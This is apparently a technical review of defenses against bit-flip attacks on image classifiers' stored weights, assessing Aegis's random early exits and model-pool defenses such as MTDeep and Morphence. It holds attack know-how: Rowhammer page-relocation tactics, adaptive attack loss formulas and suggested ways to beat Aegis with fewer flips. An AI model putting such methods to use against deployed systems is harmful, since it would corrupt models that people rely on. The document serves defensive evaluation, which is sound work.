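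Wang and colleagues designed Aegis for targeted attacks but also ran the 2019 untargeted search against it, counting the flips needed to reduce each model to random guessing. Aegis raised the number from 20 to 96 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 and from 7 to 269 for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-32, but only from 39 to 79 for the CIFAR-100 VGG-16. Within 50 flips, the attack could reduce six of the eight undefended models to random guessing, but only one of the eight with Aegis, the STL-10 ResNet-32, which needed 39. It is unclear whether this version of the search took the random exits into account.

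### Ten flips in real memory

The results above come from simulations, where the attacker can flip any bit. Wang and colleagues also carried out TBT with Rowhammer on a PC, against a ResNet-32 for Tiny-ImageNet. TBT needs several flips within one page of memory, and a page rarely has weak cells at all the required positions.

A technique called DeepSteal gets around this by moving the page between flips. The attacker's program first requests so much memory that the operating system moves the model's pages to disk. The program then releases selected pages of its own that have weak cells in useful positions. When the model next needs its weights, the operating system loads them into the released memory, and the attacker hammers the neighboring rows. The next time the page goes to disk and back, it keeps its flipped bit and will probably return to a different location, where the attacker can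 flip another bit. Movement in memory helps the attacker here because each move offers a new set of weak cells.

The attack flipped ten bits, each in a different weight, all in the row of the final layer that computes the target class's score. Six were the highest bit of their weight and two were the lowest. The attack succeeded on 77.8% of triggered images on the undefended network and 2.0% on the network with Aegis.

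The second figure probably understates what TBT can do. A simulated TBT attack with 50 flips on the same architecture and dataset succeeded on 27.9% of images against Aegis. The physical run tested only the version of TBT that ignores the exits. That run is good evidence that an attacker can flip ten chosen bits in a real machine, but the simulations are better evidence of how much Aegis helps because they tested it on more models and with more bit flips.

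### Accuracy, size and speed

Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 points, less than fixed exits did on each of the eight models. This is surprising, since the random draw sometimes makes an image exit before any classifier is confident. One possible explanation is that the draw often skips the first confident exit and uses a deeper classifier, which correctly labels some images that a shallow one would confidently get wrong. Robust training may also help. Wang and colleagues did not measure how each part affects accuracy.

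The added classifiers take the same space as in a shallow-deep network. Wang and colleagues said in their conference talk that they add 10% to 20% more parameters. That matches the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, which grew by about 13%, but not the ResNet-32, which more than tripled in size. The largest protected model in their tests took up 97.6 megabytes, which easily fits in the 4 gigabytes of memory on each of the two small computers they tried, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

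Inference on these devices took 46.1% to 59.4% of the original time on average. This is about what an even spread of exits should give, since images would pass through roughly half the network. Easy images would exit earlier and save more time, but their exits would also be more predictable.

An attacker who can time the model precisely may also be able to estimate which exit an image used, because an image that leaves at exit 2 finishes sooner than one that leaves at exit 14. This does not reveal the next exit, because Aegis draws a new one for every input. However, an attacker without a copy of the network could still use many timings to estimate the exit distribution.

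### A retest on handwritten digits

The code for Aegis is public, and a group at the University of Toronto examined the method in a course project, *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024). They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify almost perfectly. MNIST is a useful test of the exit distribution because shallow classifiers should be confident about most digits.

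They trained a ResNet-32 and a VGG-16 on MNIST and another pair on CIFAR-10, then froze all four networks and trained their exits on MNIST. The original layers of the CIFAR-10 pair were therefore never trained on digits. Every version with exits used the random draw.

Images left mostly at the early exits, and the skew was stronger for the ResNets than for the VGG-16s. Saragih and colleagues describe the even distribution in the original paper as the result of a "fragile balancing act" between two effects. The rule favors the first confident exit in the draw, while hard images tend to leave later because only deep classifiers are confident about them. The second effect is nearly absent with digits. They conclude that an attack would be easier for someone who knows what kind of data the model handles. They did not test such an attack, so how much the skew would help is still unknown.

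The retest also asked whether the simulated bit flips in robust training are necessary. Saragih and colleagues trained one version of the exits with robust training, one without it, and one with ordinary data augmentation in its place. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, in this case rotated, shifted, rescaled, blurred or with a part erased. They then ran the non-adaptive version of ProFlip with 50 flips, which had these success rates:

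| Network and its original training data | Robust training | Neither | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, MNIST | 22.4% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16, MNIST | 14.5% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 15.2% | 10.6% |

Augmentation did better than robust training in all four groups and had the lowest attack success rate of the three versions in three of them. On the VGG-16 trained on MNIST, robust training gave the worst result. Saragih and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns more from realistic changes to an image than from the outputs of a damaged network. Augmentation is also simpler because the defender does not have to guess which bits an attacker would flip.

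Most of these differences are small, though, except for the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST. The table also has no undefended network for comparison, so the success rates do not show how much the exits helped. With ten classes, about a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. If the count includes those images, an attack that did nothing would still score about 10%, and most of the figures in the table would be close to that.

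Robust training also made the exits less accurate on digits altered by rotation, blur, noise and similar changes, in three of the four groups. Augmentation reached 70.5% to 93.6% accuracy, far better than the exits with or without robust training, but its training images had undergone most of the same changes as the test images.

Saragih and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. At a shift of 0.1, the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST classified 94.7% of the altered digits correctly without exits, 59.0% with plain exits, 86.0% with robust training and 93.4% with augmentation. Robust training recovered much of the accuracy lost by adding exits to this network, but on the ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy from 49.3% with plain exits to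 24.6%. A defender who adds exits to protect the weights should therefore check whether the model has become easier to fool through its inputs.

These results come from one easy dataset, and the project does not report how much they vary across repeated runs. For the same VGG-16 with robust training, it reports 90.2% accuracy on unaltered digits in one test and 97.5% in another, so small gaps mean little. The retest also used a version of ProFlip that ignores the exits, so it did not test augmentation against an attacker who takes them into account, which is the case that matters most. Wang and colleagues' own figures suggest that robust training helps more against such an attacker than against one who ignores the exits, but nobody has yet compared it with augmentation in that setting.

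## Aegis against attackers who know its design

In most of the Aegis tests described so far, including the Toronto retest, the attackers prepared for a network without exits. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt TBT, TA-LBF and ProFlip for an adaptive attacker. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about two to three times as often as the originals, though still less often than on undefended networks.

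### A loss term for every exit

All three attacks choose bit flips by minimizing a loss, a number that shrinks as the damaged network gets closer to the behavior the attacker wants. The original attacks compute the loss from the final layer, and the adaptive versions add similar terms for every internal classifier.

TBT's loss involves a clean image x with true label y, a trigger patch Δ and a target class t. F is the final layer's output, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the output gives a high score to the label after the semicolon:

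TBT loss = CE(F(x); y) + CE(F(x + Δ); t)

CE(F(x); y) keeps clean images correctly labeled, and CE(F(x + Δ); t) pushes images with the patch toward the target class. With Cᵢ for the output of internal classifier i, the adaptive version is

adaptive TBT loss = TBT loss + Σᵢ [CE(Cᵢ(x); y) + CE(Cᵢ(x + Δ); t)].

The same patch Δ appears in every term, so one pattern of pixels has to work on classifiers at all depths.

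TA-LBF's loss is A(F) + λ·B(F), where A shrinks as the image moves toward the target label, B shrinks as predictions on other images stay closer to normal, and λ sets the balance. The adaptive version is

adaptive TA-LBF loss = TA-LBF loss + Σᵢ [A(Cᵢ) + B(Cᵢ)].

ProFlip's loss rewards the attacker for driving up the salient neurons, which are the neurons with the most influence on the target label:

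ProFlip loss = CE(F(x + Δ); t) − S(x + Δ)

adaptive ProFlip loss = CE(F(x + Δ); t) + Σᵢ CE(Cᵢ(x + Δ); t) − S′(x + Δ)

S is the output of the salient neurons. For S′, the attacker picks the neurons by their influence on the sum of all the exits' outputs. The paper prints the adaptive formula with x instead of x + Δ in the cross-entropy terms, probably a misprint, since this would also push clean images into the target class.

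Wang and colleagues expect these attacks to struggle because they would need many bit flips. Their version of TBT changes ten weights in a final layer, so covering 16 exits would mean changing 160 weights, with at least one flip each. If ProFlip selects a weight in a hidden layer, images that exit before that layer are unaffected, and if it selects one inside an internal classifier, only that exit is affected.

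The argument about attacker effort assumes that the attacker wants to control every exit. An attacker satisfied with a wrong label half the time can leave many exits alone.

### Success rates at 50 flips

The table compares the ordinary attacks on undefended networks with the adaptive attacks on Aegis. Each attacker had 50 flips.

| Network and dataset | TBT, no defense | Adaptive TBT, Aegis | TA-LBF, no defense | Adaptive TA-LBF, Aegis |
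|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 31.1% | 100% | 60.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 58.1% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 95.8% | 49.7% | 100% | 26.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 44.8% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-32, STL-10 | 100% | 31.8% | 100% | 10.2% |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 64.1% | 27.0% | 81.4% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-32, Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 28.2% | 100% | 16.2% |
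| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.4% | 51.8% | 15.0% |

Adaptive ProFlip succeeded on 25.8% to 43.6% of triggered images, compared with 77.4% to 99.1% for the ordinary attack on undefended networks.

Aegis did better than both no defense and fixed exits in all 24 comparisons. Its margin over fixed exits was often wide. For example, the mean success rate of adaptive TA-LBF was 93% with fixed exits and 31% with Aegis. The comparison with fixed exits is the best evidence in the paper that the random draw itself helps against an informed attacker, because the fixed-exit networks had the same structure and confidence thresholds.

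Compared with an undefended network, Aegis reduced attack success by much less than the five- to tenfold reported in the paper's abstract. On average, it cut the success rate by a factor of 2.0 for TBT, 2.6 for TA-LBF and 2.4 for ProFlip. It helped least on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, where TBT's success rate fell only from 71.1% to 58.1%.

Even these factors overstate Aegis's protection, because an informed attacker would choose the best attack for each network. ProFlip did better than TBT on some networks and worse on others. An attacker who picked the better of these two adaptive backdoor attacks each time would succeed on 34.5% to 58.1% of triggered images, with a mean of 45%, compared with a mean of 92% on the undefended networks.

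On Tiny-ImageNet, the adaptive version of TA-LBF did worse than the ordinary one on both networks (16.2% against 20.1% on ResNet-32, and 15.0% against 17.3% on VGG-16). The optimization must have missed better sets of bit flips, as in some of the tests with fixed exits.

### What "mitigated" means

In the adaptive attacks, TA-LBF still succeeded about three times in five against Aegis on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, though Wang and colleagues say Aegis effectively mitigates these attacks. They attacked 1,000 images on each dataset, one at a time, with a separate set of flips for each. An attacker who needs one particular image mislabeled would therefore succeed more often than not.

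The word "mitigated" fits the paper's stated goal of making attacks need more flips better than it fits the success rates. Testing whether Aegis meets that goal would require counting the flips an adaptive attacker needs to reach, say, a 90% success rate with and without Aegis. The adaptive tests instead fix the number of flips and compare success rates. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues report a 35-fold increase in the flips needed to match ProFlip's original success rate, but they do not say that the attacker in that comparison knew about the exits.

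Adaptive attackers also got up to 500 flips on the VGG-16 for CIFAR-100. At every budget, attacks succeeded less often against Aegis than against the other defenses compared, but this doesn't show that Aegis stops most attacks. Ordinary ProFlip reached a 58.3% success rate on this model, so an informed attacker can achieve at least that with 500 flips.

For TBT and TA-LBF, the two attacks on final layers, knowing about the exits matters more than the number of flips. On this VGG-16, the adaptive versions of both attacks reached a 44.8% success rate with 50 flips, more than three times the rate of the ordinary versions with 500.

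### Flips in the first three layers

Since early layers feed most of the exits, an attacker might damage those layers instead of the exits. Wang and colleagues tested this by restricting ProFlip to the first three hidden layers. They could not do the same with TBT or TA-LBF, which have to change weights connected directly to the target class.

Only the first layer is on every path. Aegis puts an exit after each layer, so an image that leaves at exit 1 skips all later layers. In the example with 16 exits and three candidates, even an image that every classifier is confident about passes through layer 2 in 81% of inferences and layer 3 in 65%. Harder images pass through both layers almost every time.

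The table compares this attack with adaptive ProFlip, which could flip bits in any layer. The last column shows how much the attack on the first three layers reduces clean accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Any layer | First three layers | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 38.4% | 40.5% | 18.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 49.5% | 21.5 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 25.8% | 22.8% | 6.2 |
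| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 33.7% | 37.0% | 8.8 |
| ResNet-32, STL-10 | 41.3% | 48.4% | 23.1 |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 34.5% | 51.7% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-32, Tiny-ImageNet | 36.1% | 30.3% | 27.8 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 40.8% | 51.3% | 10.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the attack is ineffective because a flip in an early layer cannot guarantee the target label at every later exit and because the loss of accuracy makes the attack easy to detect.

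The success rates do not support the first reason, at least compared with the other attacks. The attack restricted to three layers did better in six of the eight cases, including by 17 points for VGG-16 on STL-10. A thorough search over all layers would never do worse than a search over three, because it can choose any set of flips that the smaller search can. The full search therefore either misses good flips or favors flips that preserve accuracy, although its loss as printed has no term for clean images.

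The loss of accuracy is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The original ProFlip lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, but the restricted attack lowered it by 6.2 to 10.4 points in four of the eight cases. TBT lowered accuracy by 9.6 points in its main CIFAR-10 result, and Rakin and colleagues still counted it as a targeted attack when they introduced it. An operator also needs labeled images to measure a drop of this size in a deployed model. On the STL-10 VGG-16, the backdoor works half the time and lowers accuracy by 8.9 points.

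The detection argument is much weaker if the attacker wants the accuracy loss. In the worst case, 50 flips lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet from about 53% to 25% and planted a backdoor that worked on 30% of triggered images. ProFlip isn't designed to reduce accuracy, so an attack that is should do more damage with the same number of flips.

Yao and colleagues found that the most damaging flips cluster in the first and last few layers of a network. They think early errors grow as they pass through the network, while errors near the end change the answer directly. About half of the 13 flips that DeepHammer used on a VGG-16 were in layers near the front, where early exits offer the least protection. All three flips it needed on a VGG-11 were in the last three layers, which many images would skip under Aegis.

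An operator who notices the drop can still limit the harm by reloading a clean copy of the weights. But Aegis cannot detect the damage, so the operator would need a separate monitor.

### The untargeted test

In the untargeted test, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix, Aegis raised the number of flips needed by a factor of 2.0 to 38.4. The factor was above 4.8 in only two of the eight cases, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and VGG-16 on STL-10. The STL-10 model needed 3,068 flips instead of 117.

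It is unclear from the appendix whether this attacker knew about the exits. Wang and colleagues mention "non-adaptive and adaptive scenarios" when they introduce the results, but report only one count per network with Aegis. They say they used the attack's published code with its recommended settings, and give no adaptive loss for it. The attacker was therefore probably not adaptive.

The test may also favor Aegis, because robust training prepares the exits for damage very similar to that caused by the 2019 search.

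An adaptive attack could measure the network's error at every exit instead of only at the final layer, or concentrate on the first layer. On CIFAR-10, 20 first-layer flips were enough against an undefended VGG-16, while the unrestricted search needed 74 flips against the same architecture with Aegis. Robust training might make the exits tolerate some first-layer damage, but until someone tests this, 74 is better read as an upper bound on the flips needed to defeat Aegis.

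A real attacker may also be able to achieve some of the higher flip counts. At DeepHammer's speed, the 96 flips needed for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 would take about eight minutes. This estimate assumes the attacker can place a useful weight on a suitable weak cell for every flip, which gets harder as the number of flips grows.

Quantized networks usually store a few sensitive numbers, such as the bias terms added to each layer's output, with higher precision, and these may be easier to attack than the 8-bit weights. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) flipped random bits in these numbers in six quantized networks. A median of 7 to 32 flips reduced five of them to random guessing, though the sixth, a ResNet-50, held up. For a 121-layer DenseNet, the median was 14 flips out of more than 58 million bits. The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights.

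Abumandour describes Aegis as a defense against targeted attacks only and did not test his attack on it. Damage to a bias in the first layer would reach every exit, while damage in later layers would affect only the images that get that far. It is therefore uncertain how much Aegis would help against his attack. Aegis's own untargeted test would not reveal a weakness to bias damage, because the 2019 search flips only weights.

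### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

The adaptive tests did not include an attack that combines flips in the shared layers with flips in the exits. TBT and TA-LBF could change only the last layer of each exit, so each flip affected only the images that left at that exit. ProFlip could flip bits anywhere, but according to Wang and colleagues its flips tend to end up in one layer, and exits before that layer keep working normally. An attacker who made 20 flips in an early layer and 30 in the most-used exits might do better than any of the three.

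The adaptive losses also give every exit the same weight, regardless of how often images use it, and neither the number of candidates *q* nor the confidence threshold appears in the formulas. An expected-loss attack would weight each exit by the probability that an image leaves there.

Equal weights are especially inefficient for TA-LBF, because its attacker can find the victim image's most-used exit in advance and use the whole budget on it. That exit is the shallowest confident one, or the final layer if no classifier is confident, and it handles *q*/*n* of the inferences, where *n* is the number of exits.

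In the ResNet-32 for STL-10, *q* is 5, so the targeted exit handles 31% of inferences if the network has 16 exits and 16% if it has 32. Both shares exceed the 10.2% of images on which adaptive TA-LBF succeeded against Aegis. On the same network with fixed exits, the attack succeeded on every image, which suggests that 50 flips are enough to corrupt the exit an image uses. A simpler attack on a single exit should therefore do better than the one tested, provided the corrupted classifier is confident in its wrong answer.

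TBT's results also look beatable. In the physical test on the undefended ResNet-32 for Tiny-ImageNet, ten flips in the final layer were enough for a 77.8% success rate. If the protected network has 16 exits, an attacker could use 50 flips to corrupt the five shallowest, with ten flips each. With *q* = 3, about 71% of draws include at least one of those five exits, and the image leaves at the first of them if that exit gives a confident wrong answer. If each exit were as easy to corrupt as the final layer, the attack would succeed about 55% of the time, compared with 28.2% for adaptive TBT on this network.

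That estimate is rough because a single patch would have to fool five classifiers at different depths, and it covers only a tenth of the image, so it may have less influence on the features in shallow layers. Still, the TA-LBF results suggest that 50 flips can corrupt several exits. With *q* = 2, no exit of a 16-exit network handles more than 12.5% of inferences, yet adaptive TA-LBF succeeded 59.8% of the time on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32. That success rate requires about five corrupted exits for an average image, and more if the network has more than 16 exits.

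The success rates are also per inference, so they leave out what an attacker gains by submitting the same image repeatedly.

The simulations also favored the attacker by allowing any bit to be flipped, while a real attacker needs a weak cell in the right place for each flip. Wang and colleagues tested no adaptive attack in physical memory. The adaptive success rates are therefore lower bounds for an attacker with 50 freely chosen flips, but not necessarily for one using Rowhammer.

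### Newer attacks

No published attack designed for Aegis has turned up since the paper appeared in 2023. The only retest found, a Toronto project by Saragih and colleagues, used ordinary ProFlip. The evidence on adaptive attackers therefore comes entirely from the team that designed the defense.

The attacks in the Aegis tests date from 2019 to 2021, and backdoor attacks have since come to require fewer bit flips. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on Rowhammer backdoors, the more recent OneFlip attack needs to flip only one bit in the whole model.

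Attacks that need fewer bit flips per exit would undermine the main argument that Aegis takes too many flips to attack. If an attacker needs ten flips per exit, controlling all 16 exits takes 160, far beyond the budget of 50. If one flip per exit were enough, it would take 16, fewer than the 24 that DeepHammer needed in its hardest case. OneFlip uses a single flip, but it was not designed for a network with many exits, and whether it works on small internal classifiers is an open question.

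*ROBBIN* also reports that hammering a row can flip weak cells besides the intended one, a problem for attackers that the Aegis simulations leave out. Because the attacker designed the backdoor without these extra flips, they can unpredictably lower its success rate and the model's accuracy. In 8-bit weights, an unintended flip in a top bit can overwhelm the backdoor. Such flips are more likely when a method needs many intended ones, so spreading flips across many exits may be harder for an attacker than the simulations suggest.

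Another way around Aegis is to attack a model's compiled machine code instead of its weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) presents such an attack, and classes Aegis as only a partial defense even against attacks on weights, because it raises the number of bit flips needed without preventing the attack. The paper bases this assessment on the design of Aegis, not on a test. Its attack could not have been run on a compiled version of Aegis because the compilers do not support randomized exits.

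## Choosing one of several models at random

Aegis keeps a single network, so an attacker can target the first layers, which almost every inference path uses. A defender with more memory can store several complete models and pick one at random for each input. Because the models share no stored bits, flipping bits in one leaves the others intact.

Researchers developed this approach to stop adversarial examples, which don't change the weights. The success rates they report measure how often altered images fool a pool of models, so they are not evidence about flipped bits. However, the way each design stores and selects its models determines how many bits an attacker would need to flip.

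### MTDeep's game

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, train several networks for the same task and draw one at random for each image. They set the probabilities by solving a game instead of drawing uniformly, because some networks are easier to fool than others.

The defender moves first and commits to a probability for each network. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching the system, then uses the attack that works best against that mix. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Some users are not attackers, so the defender also has to keep accuracy high on ordinary images. With α for the probability that a user is an attacker, the defender maximizes

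α × (accuracy on attacked images) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary images).

Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks on the MNIST digits. They used a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only dense layers, and a recurrent network, which reads the image as a sequence. The attacker has three attacks, one computed against each network with the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassifies under each attack.

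| Network drawn | Attack on the CNN | Attack on the MLP | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37% | 52.46% | 25.35% |
| MLP | 63.63% | 98.04% | 61.90% |
| Recurrent network | 64.28% | 75.92% | 90.35% |

The CNN is the safest single choice, but an attacker who knows that the defender always uses it can fool it on 88.4% of images. Now suppose every user is an attacker (α = 1) and the defender draws the CNN with probability *a*, the MLP with probability *b* and the recurrent network with probability *c*. The three attacks then succeed on these percentages of images:

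- attack on the CNN: 88.37*a* + 63.63*b* + 64.28*c*
- attack on the MLP: 52.46*a* + 98.04*b* + 75.92*c*
- attack on the recurrent network: 25.35*a* + 61.90*b* + 90.35*c*

The attacker picks the attack with the highest of the three fooling rates, so the defender wants that rate to be as low as possible. For this table, that happens when all three rates are equal. Setting them equal, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1, gives *a* = 0.27, *b* = 0.06 and *c* = 0.67, the mix that Sengupta and colleagues report. Every attack then fools 70.8% of images. The defender cannot do better, because an attacker who mixes the three attacks with probabilities 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15 fools 70.8% of images whichever network the defender draws.

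A uniform draw does worse than the best mix. The attack on the MLP would fool the defender on 75.5% of images, because the defender would use the weakest network a third of the time. The best mix still uses the MLP 6% of the time because the MLP resists the attack on the recurrent network better than the recurrent network does. The MLP adds very little, though, and the best mix without it is fooled on 71.3% of images.

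The gain over a single network is modest because an image that fools one network often fools the others. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with differential immunity. For each attack, they compare the highest misclassification rate among the networks with the lowest:

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1)

The differential immunity of the pool is the smallest of these values. It is close to 0 if some attack harms all networks equally and 1 if every attack leaves at least one network unharmed. The attack on the CNN gives the smallest of the three values, (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) / 89.37 = 0.29.

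A test with six standard ImageNet classifiers gave a similar score, 0.34. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern of small pixel changes that fools one network on most images. MTDeep used four of the six networks and kept 42% accuracy, while the best single network kept 22% against the attack that hurt it most.

Sengupta and colleagues also trained the three digit classifiers on adversarial examples and added a fourth attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools a network. They report that MTDeep misclassified about 24% of attacked images, compared with 20% for the CNN alone. The 24% cannot be the result of solving the game, because the defender could do better by always using the CNN. It probably comes from choosing among the classifiers uniformly, which gives 23.3% on their payoffs. The actual solution uses the CNN 60% of the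 time and the MLP 40%, and misclassifies 16% of attacked images. However, they tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on 20 images, so the advantage over the CNN amounts to less than one image.

MTDeep's guarantee holds only for the attacks on its list. An attacker can also compute one change to the input that fools all the networks, as an expected-loss attack would. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) raise this objection to choosing at random among a few models that the attacker knows, in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*.

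### Morphence: retiring the pool

An attacker can study a fixed pool for as long as necessary. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, replace the whole pool after a set number of queries, 1,000 in their tests. They make each pool of ten models from one base model:

1. Add random noise to the base model's weights to get ten different copies.
2. Retrain each copy on its own transformed version of the training images, for example shifted or rotated, to recover the accuracy lost to the noise.
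3. Train some of the copies on adversarial examples, five of the ten for MNIST and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.

Morphence runs each query through all ten models in its pool and returns the label from the most confident one, rather than choosing a model at random. Randomness affects only how the system makes each pool, so the same image always gets the same answer until the next pool takes over.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the base model's accuracy from 83.6% to 1.3%, while Morphence with eight adversarially trained models kept 44.5%. Morphence kept 36.4% against the fast gradient sign method, no better than the 36.6% of a single adversarially trained model. The attacker saw only the base model in both attacks. Morphence's large gain against Carlini–Wagner therefore comes mostly from the attack's images transferring poorly to other models, including retrained copies of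 the base model.

Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing the pool of models stops an attack that has already worked. They computed adversarial examples by querying the first pool and replayed them on the next four. On MNIST, 87% of the previously successful images failed, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% did. The pools share a base model, and on harder images their members tend to make the same mistakes.

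The system has to finish a new pool before the stored ones run out. If *K* pools are waiting, a pool serves *Q* queries, a query takes time *t* and making a pool takes time *T*, then *K* × *Q* × *t* must be larger than *T*. For example, if making a pool takes an hour, a query takes 10 milliseconds and five pools are waiting, each pool has to serve at least 72,000 queries, which takes 12 minutes at full load. The experiments did not test this limit, because Amich and Eshete made five pools in advance and sent only 5,000 queries.

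*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), a later version, adds a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data. Suspicious inputs go to the adversarially trained models and ordinary ones to the other models. The most confident model in the chosen group still makes the prediction.

### Voting on an embedded computer

Song, Yan and Tan designed a system to protect cameras in cars and similar devices from attackers who might, for example, put a sticker on a road sign. The manufacturer installs the same network in every product, and anyone who buys one can extract it. Each device therefore makes its own secret variants, called fork models, by adding random noise to the factory network's weights and retraining. Making 20 fork models for road signs took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor, and a car could do this while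 parked.

All 20 fork models classify each image, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the models disagree, the system treats the image as a possible attack and can ask a human. In tests with Carlini–Wagner attack images that always fooled the factory network, the majority vote was correct up to 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and road signs.

Running 20 networks is slow, so Song and colleagues added a version that draws three fork models at random and stops if enough of them agree. Otherwise it adds randomly drawn models one at a time. Depending on the agreement required, it ran between 3.08 and 8.37 models on average and took about 20% to 50% of the time of running all 20 in parallel. On the road signs, with a 4% false alarm rate on clean images, stopping early lowered the share of attacks defeated by 2.2 percentage points.

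*Sardino*, by Song, Yan and colleagues, shortened the renewal time from 45 minutes to milliseconds. It stores a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into the weights of a complete classifier. On the same computer, the generator produces 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds, so every video frame can have a new ensemble. Its road-sign classifiers were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for a network trained directly.

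*HybridMTD* combines the random draw with voting by choosing a random subset of models for each input and taking the majority label. Its tests covered both altered inputs and poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. Neither kind of attack changes a model's stored weights.

The threat models of the two embedded systems exclude an attacker inside the device. Song, Yan and Tan assume that attackers cannot corrupt the system, and Sardino's designers argue that an intruder who could read each new ensemble would subvert the whole system directly. Rowhammer does not quite fit either case, since an attacker with an ordinary user account can use it to flip bits without controlling the rest of the machine.

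### Switching blocks or precision

Random selection can also apply to parts of a network. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) divides a network into blocks and gives each block several parallel channels with the same structure but different weights. Each inference uses one randomly chosen channel in each block, and training makes every possible path about as accurate as the original network.

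If a network picks one channel at random in each block, five blocks with four channels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 paths but take only as much memory as four networks. The number of paths overstates the protection against flipped weights, though, because an attacker who corrupts all four channels of one block affects every path. The attacker can choose the block that takes the fewest flips to damage, and needs four sets of flips, the same as for four separate networks.

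A device could also round its weights to 4, 6 or 8 bits at random for each input, which changes the result slightly and may disrupt an adversarial example. This does little against flips in the top bit if all precisions come from one stored set of weights. For example, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 00000101 gives 10000101. Keeping only the top four bits turns the original into 0000, which is 0, and the damaged version into 1000, which is −8, the lowest value that four bits can hold. Lower precision removes only flips in the low bits, and most flips in Wang and colleagues' physical attack were in the top bit.

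### Flipping bits in a pool of models

None of the tests of MTDeep, Morphence or the fork models involved flipped bits, so the number of flips an attacker would need has to be worked out from the designs.

Separately stored models give MTDeep's game a very different payoff table, because flips in one model have no effect on another. Suppose a defender stores the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 and VGG-16 from the Aegis tests and draws one for each input. If the attacker spends all 50 flips on one model, TA-LBF succeeds on these shares of images:

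| Network drawn | Flips in the ResNet-32 | Flips in the VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 70.2% |

The best mix draws the ResNet-32 41% of the time and the VGG-16 59%, which makes the two attacks equally successful. Each then succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a uniform draw. The differential immunity is 1, the maximum. Sengupta and colleagues struggled to achieve this against altered images, but storing the models separately achieves it against bit flips in a single model.

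An attacker with 100 flips could corrupt both networks, and the random draw would then provide almost no protection. In general, with *k* equally vulnerable models and a uniform draw, corrupting each model restores 1/*k* of the attacker's original success rate, and restoring all of it takes *k* times as many flips.

The same reasoning applies to untargeted attacks. Rakin and colleagues ruined a ResNet-18 with 13 bit flips. If a system chose at random between that model and three intact models with the same original accuracy, its average accuracy would fall only from 69.8% to about 52%.

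Identical copies would do as well as different models by this count, since they share no physical bits, but the attacker could search for the right bits once and flip the same ones in each copy. With separately trained models, the attacker has to repeat the search for each one.

Fork models add some secrecy because random noise on the device determines their exact weights. An attacker who knows only the factory network can plan bit flips on it, but these may not work on the forks. Flipping the top bit lowers a positive weight but raises a negative one. Noise and retraining can change the sign of many small weights, so some planned flips would change weights in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended. This would hinder a targeted attack more than an untargeted one, which only needs to cause large errors. The secrecy is lost if the attacker recovers the new weights through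 a side channel.

The rule for selecting a model matters as much as the number of models. Morphence uses the prediction of its most confident model, which is a poor rule against a backdoor. TBT raises the target class's score on triggered images, so a single corrupted model is likely to be the most confident of the ten and could decide the label of nearly every triggered image, even if the other nine are intact. The pool would also give the attacker ten chances to find a model whose important bits can be matched with weak memory cells.

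Morphence-2.0 can make it even easier to predict which model will be used. With nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models trained on adversarial examples, only one is left for ordinary inputs. TA-LBF does not alter the image it targets, so that image would nearly always go to this one model.

A full vote is much harder to defeat, because the attacker has to corrupt about half the pool. If all 20 fork models vote, five corrupted ones cannot outvote 15 that agree on the right label. Unlike Aegis, a vote can also reveal tampering, through disagreement among the models. A model that an untargeted attack has reduced to guessing would disagree with the others on most images, so alarms would rise sharply. A backdoor would raise alarms only when someone uses the trigger.

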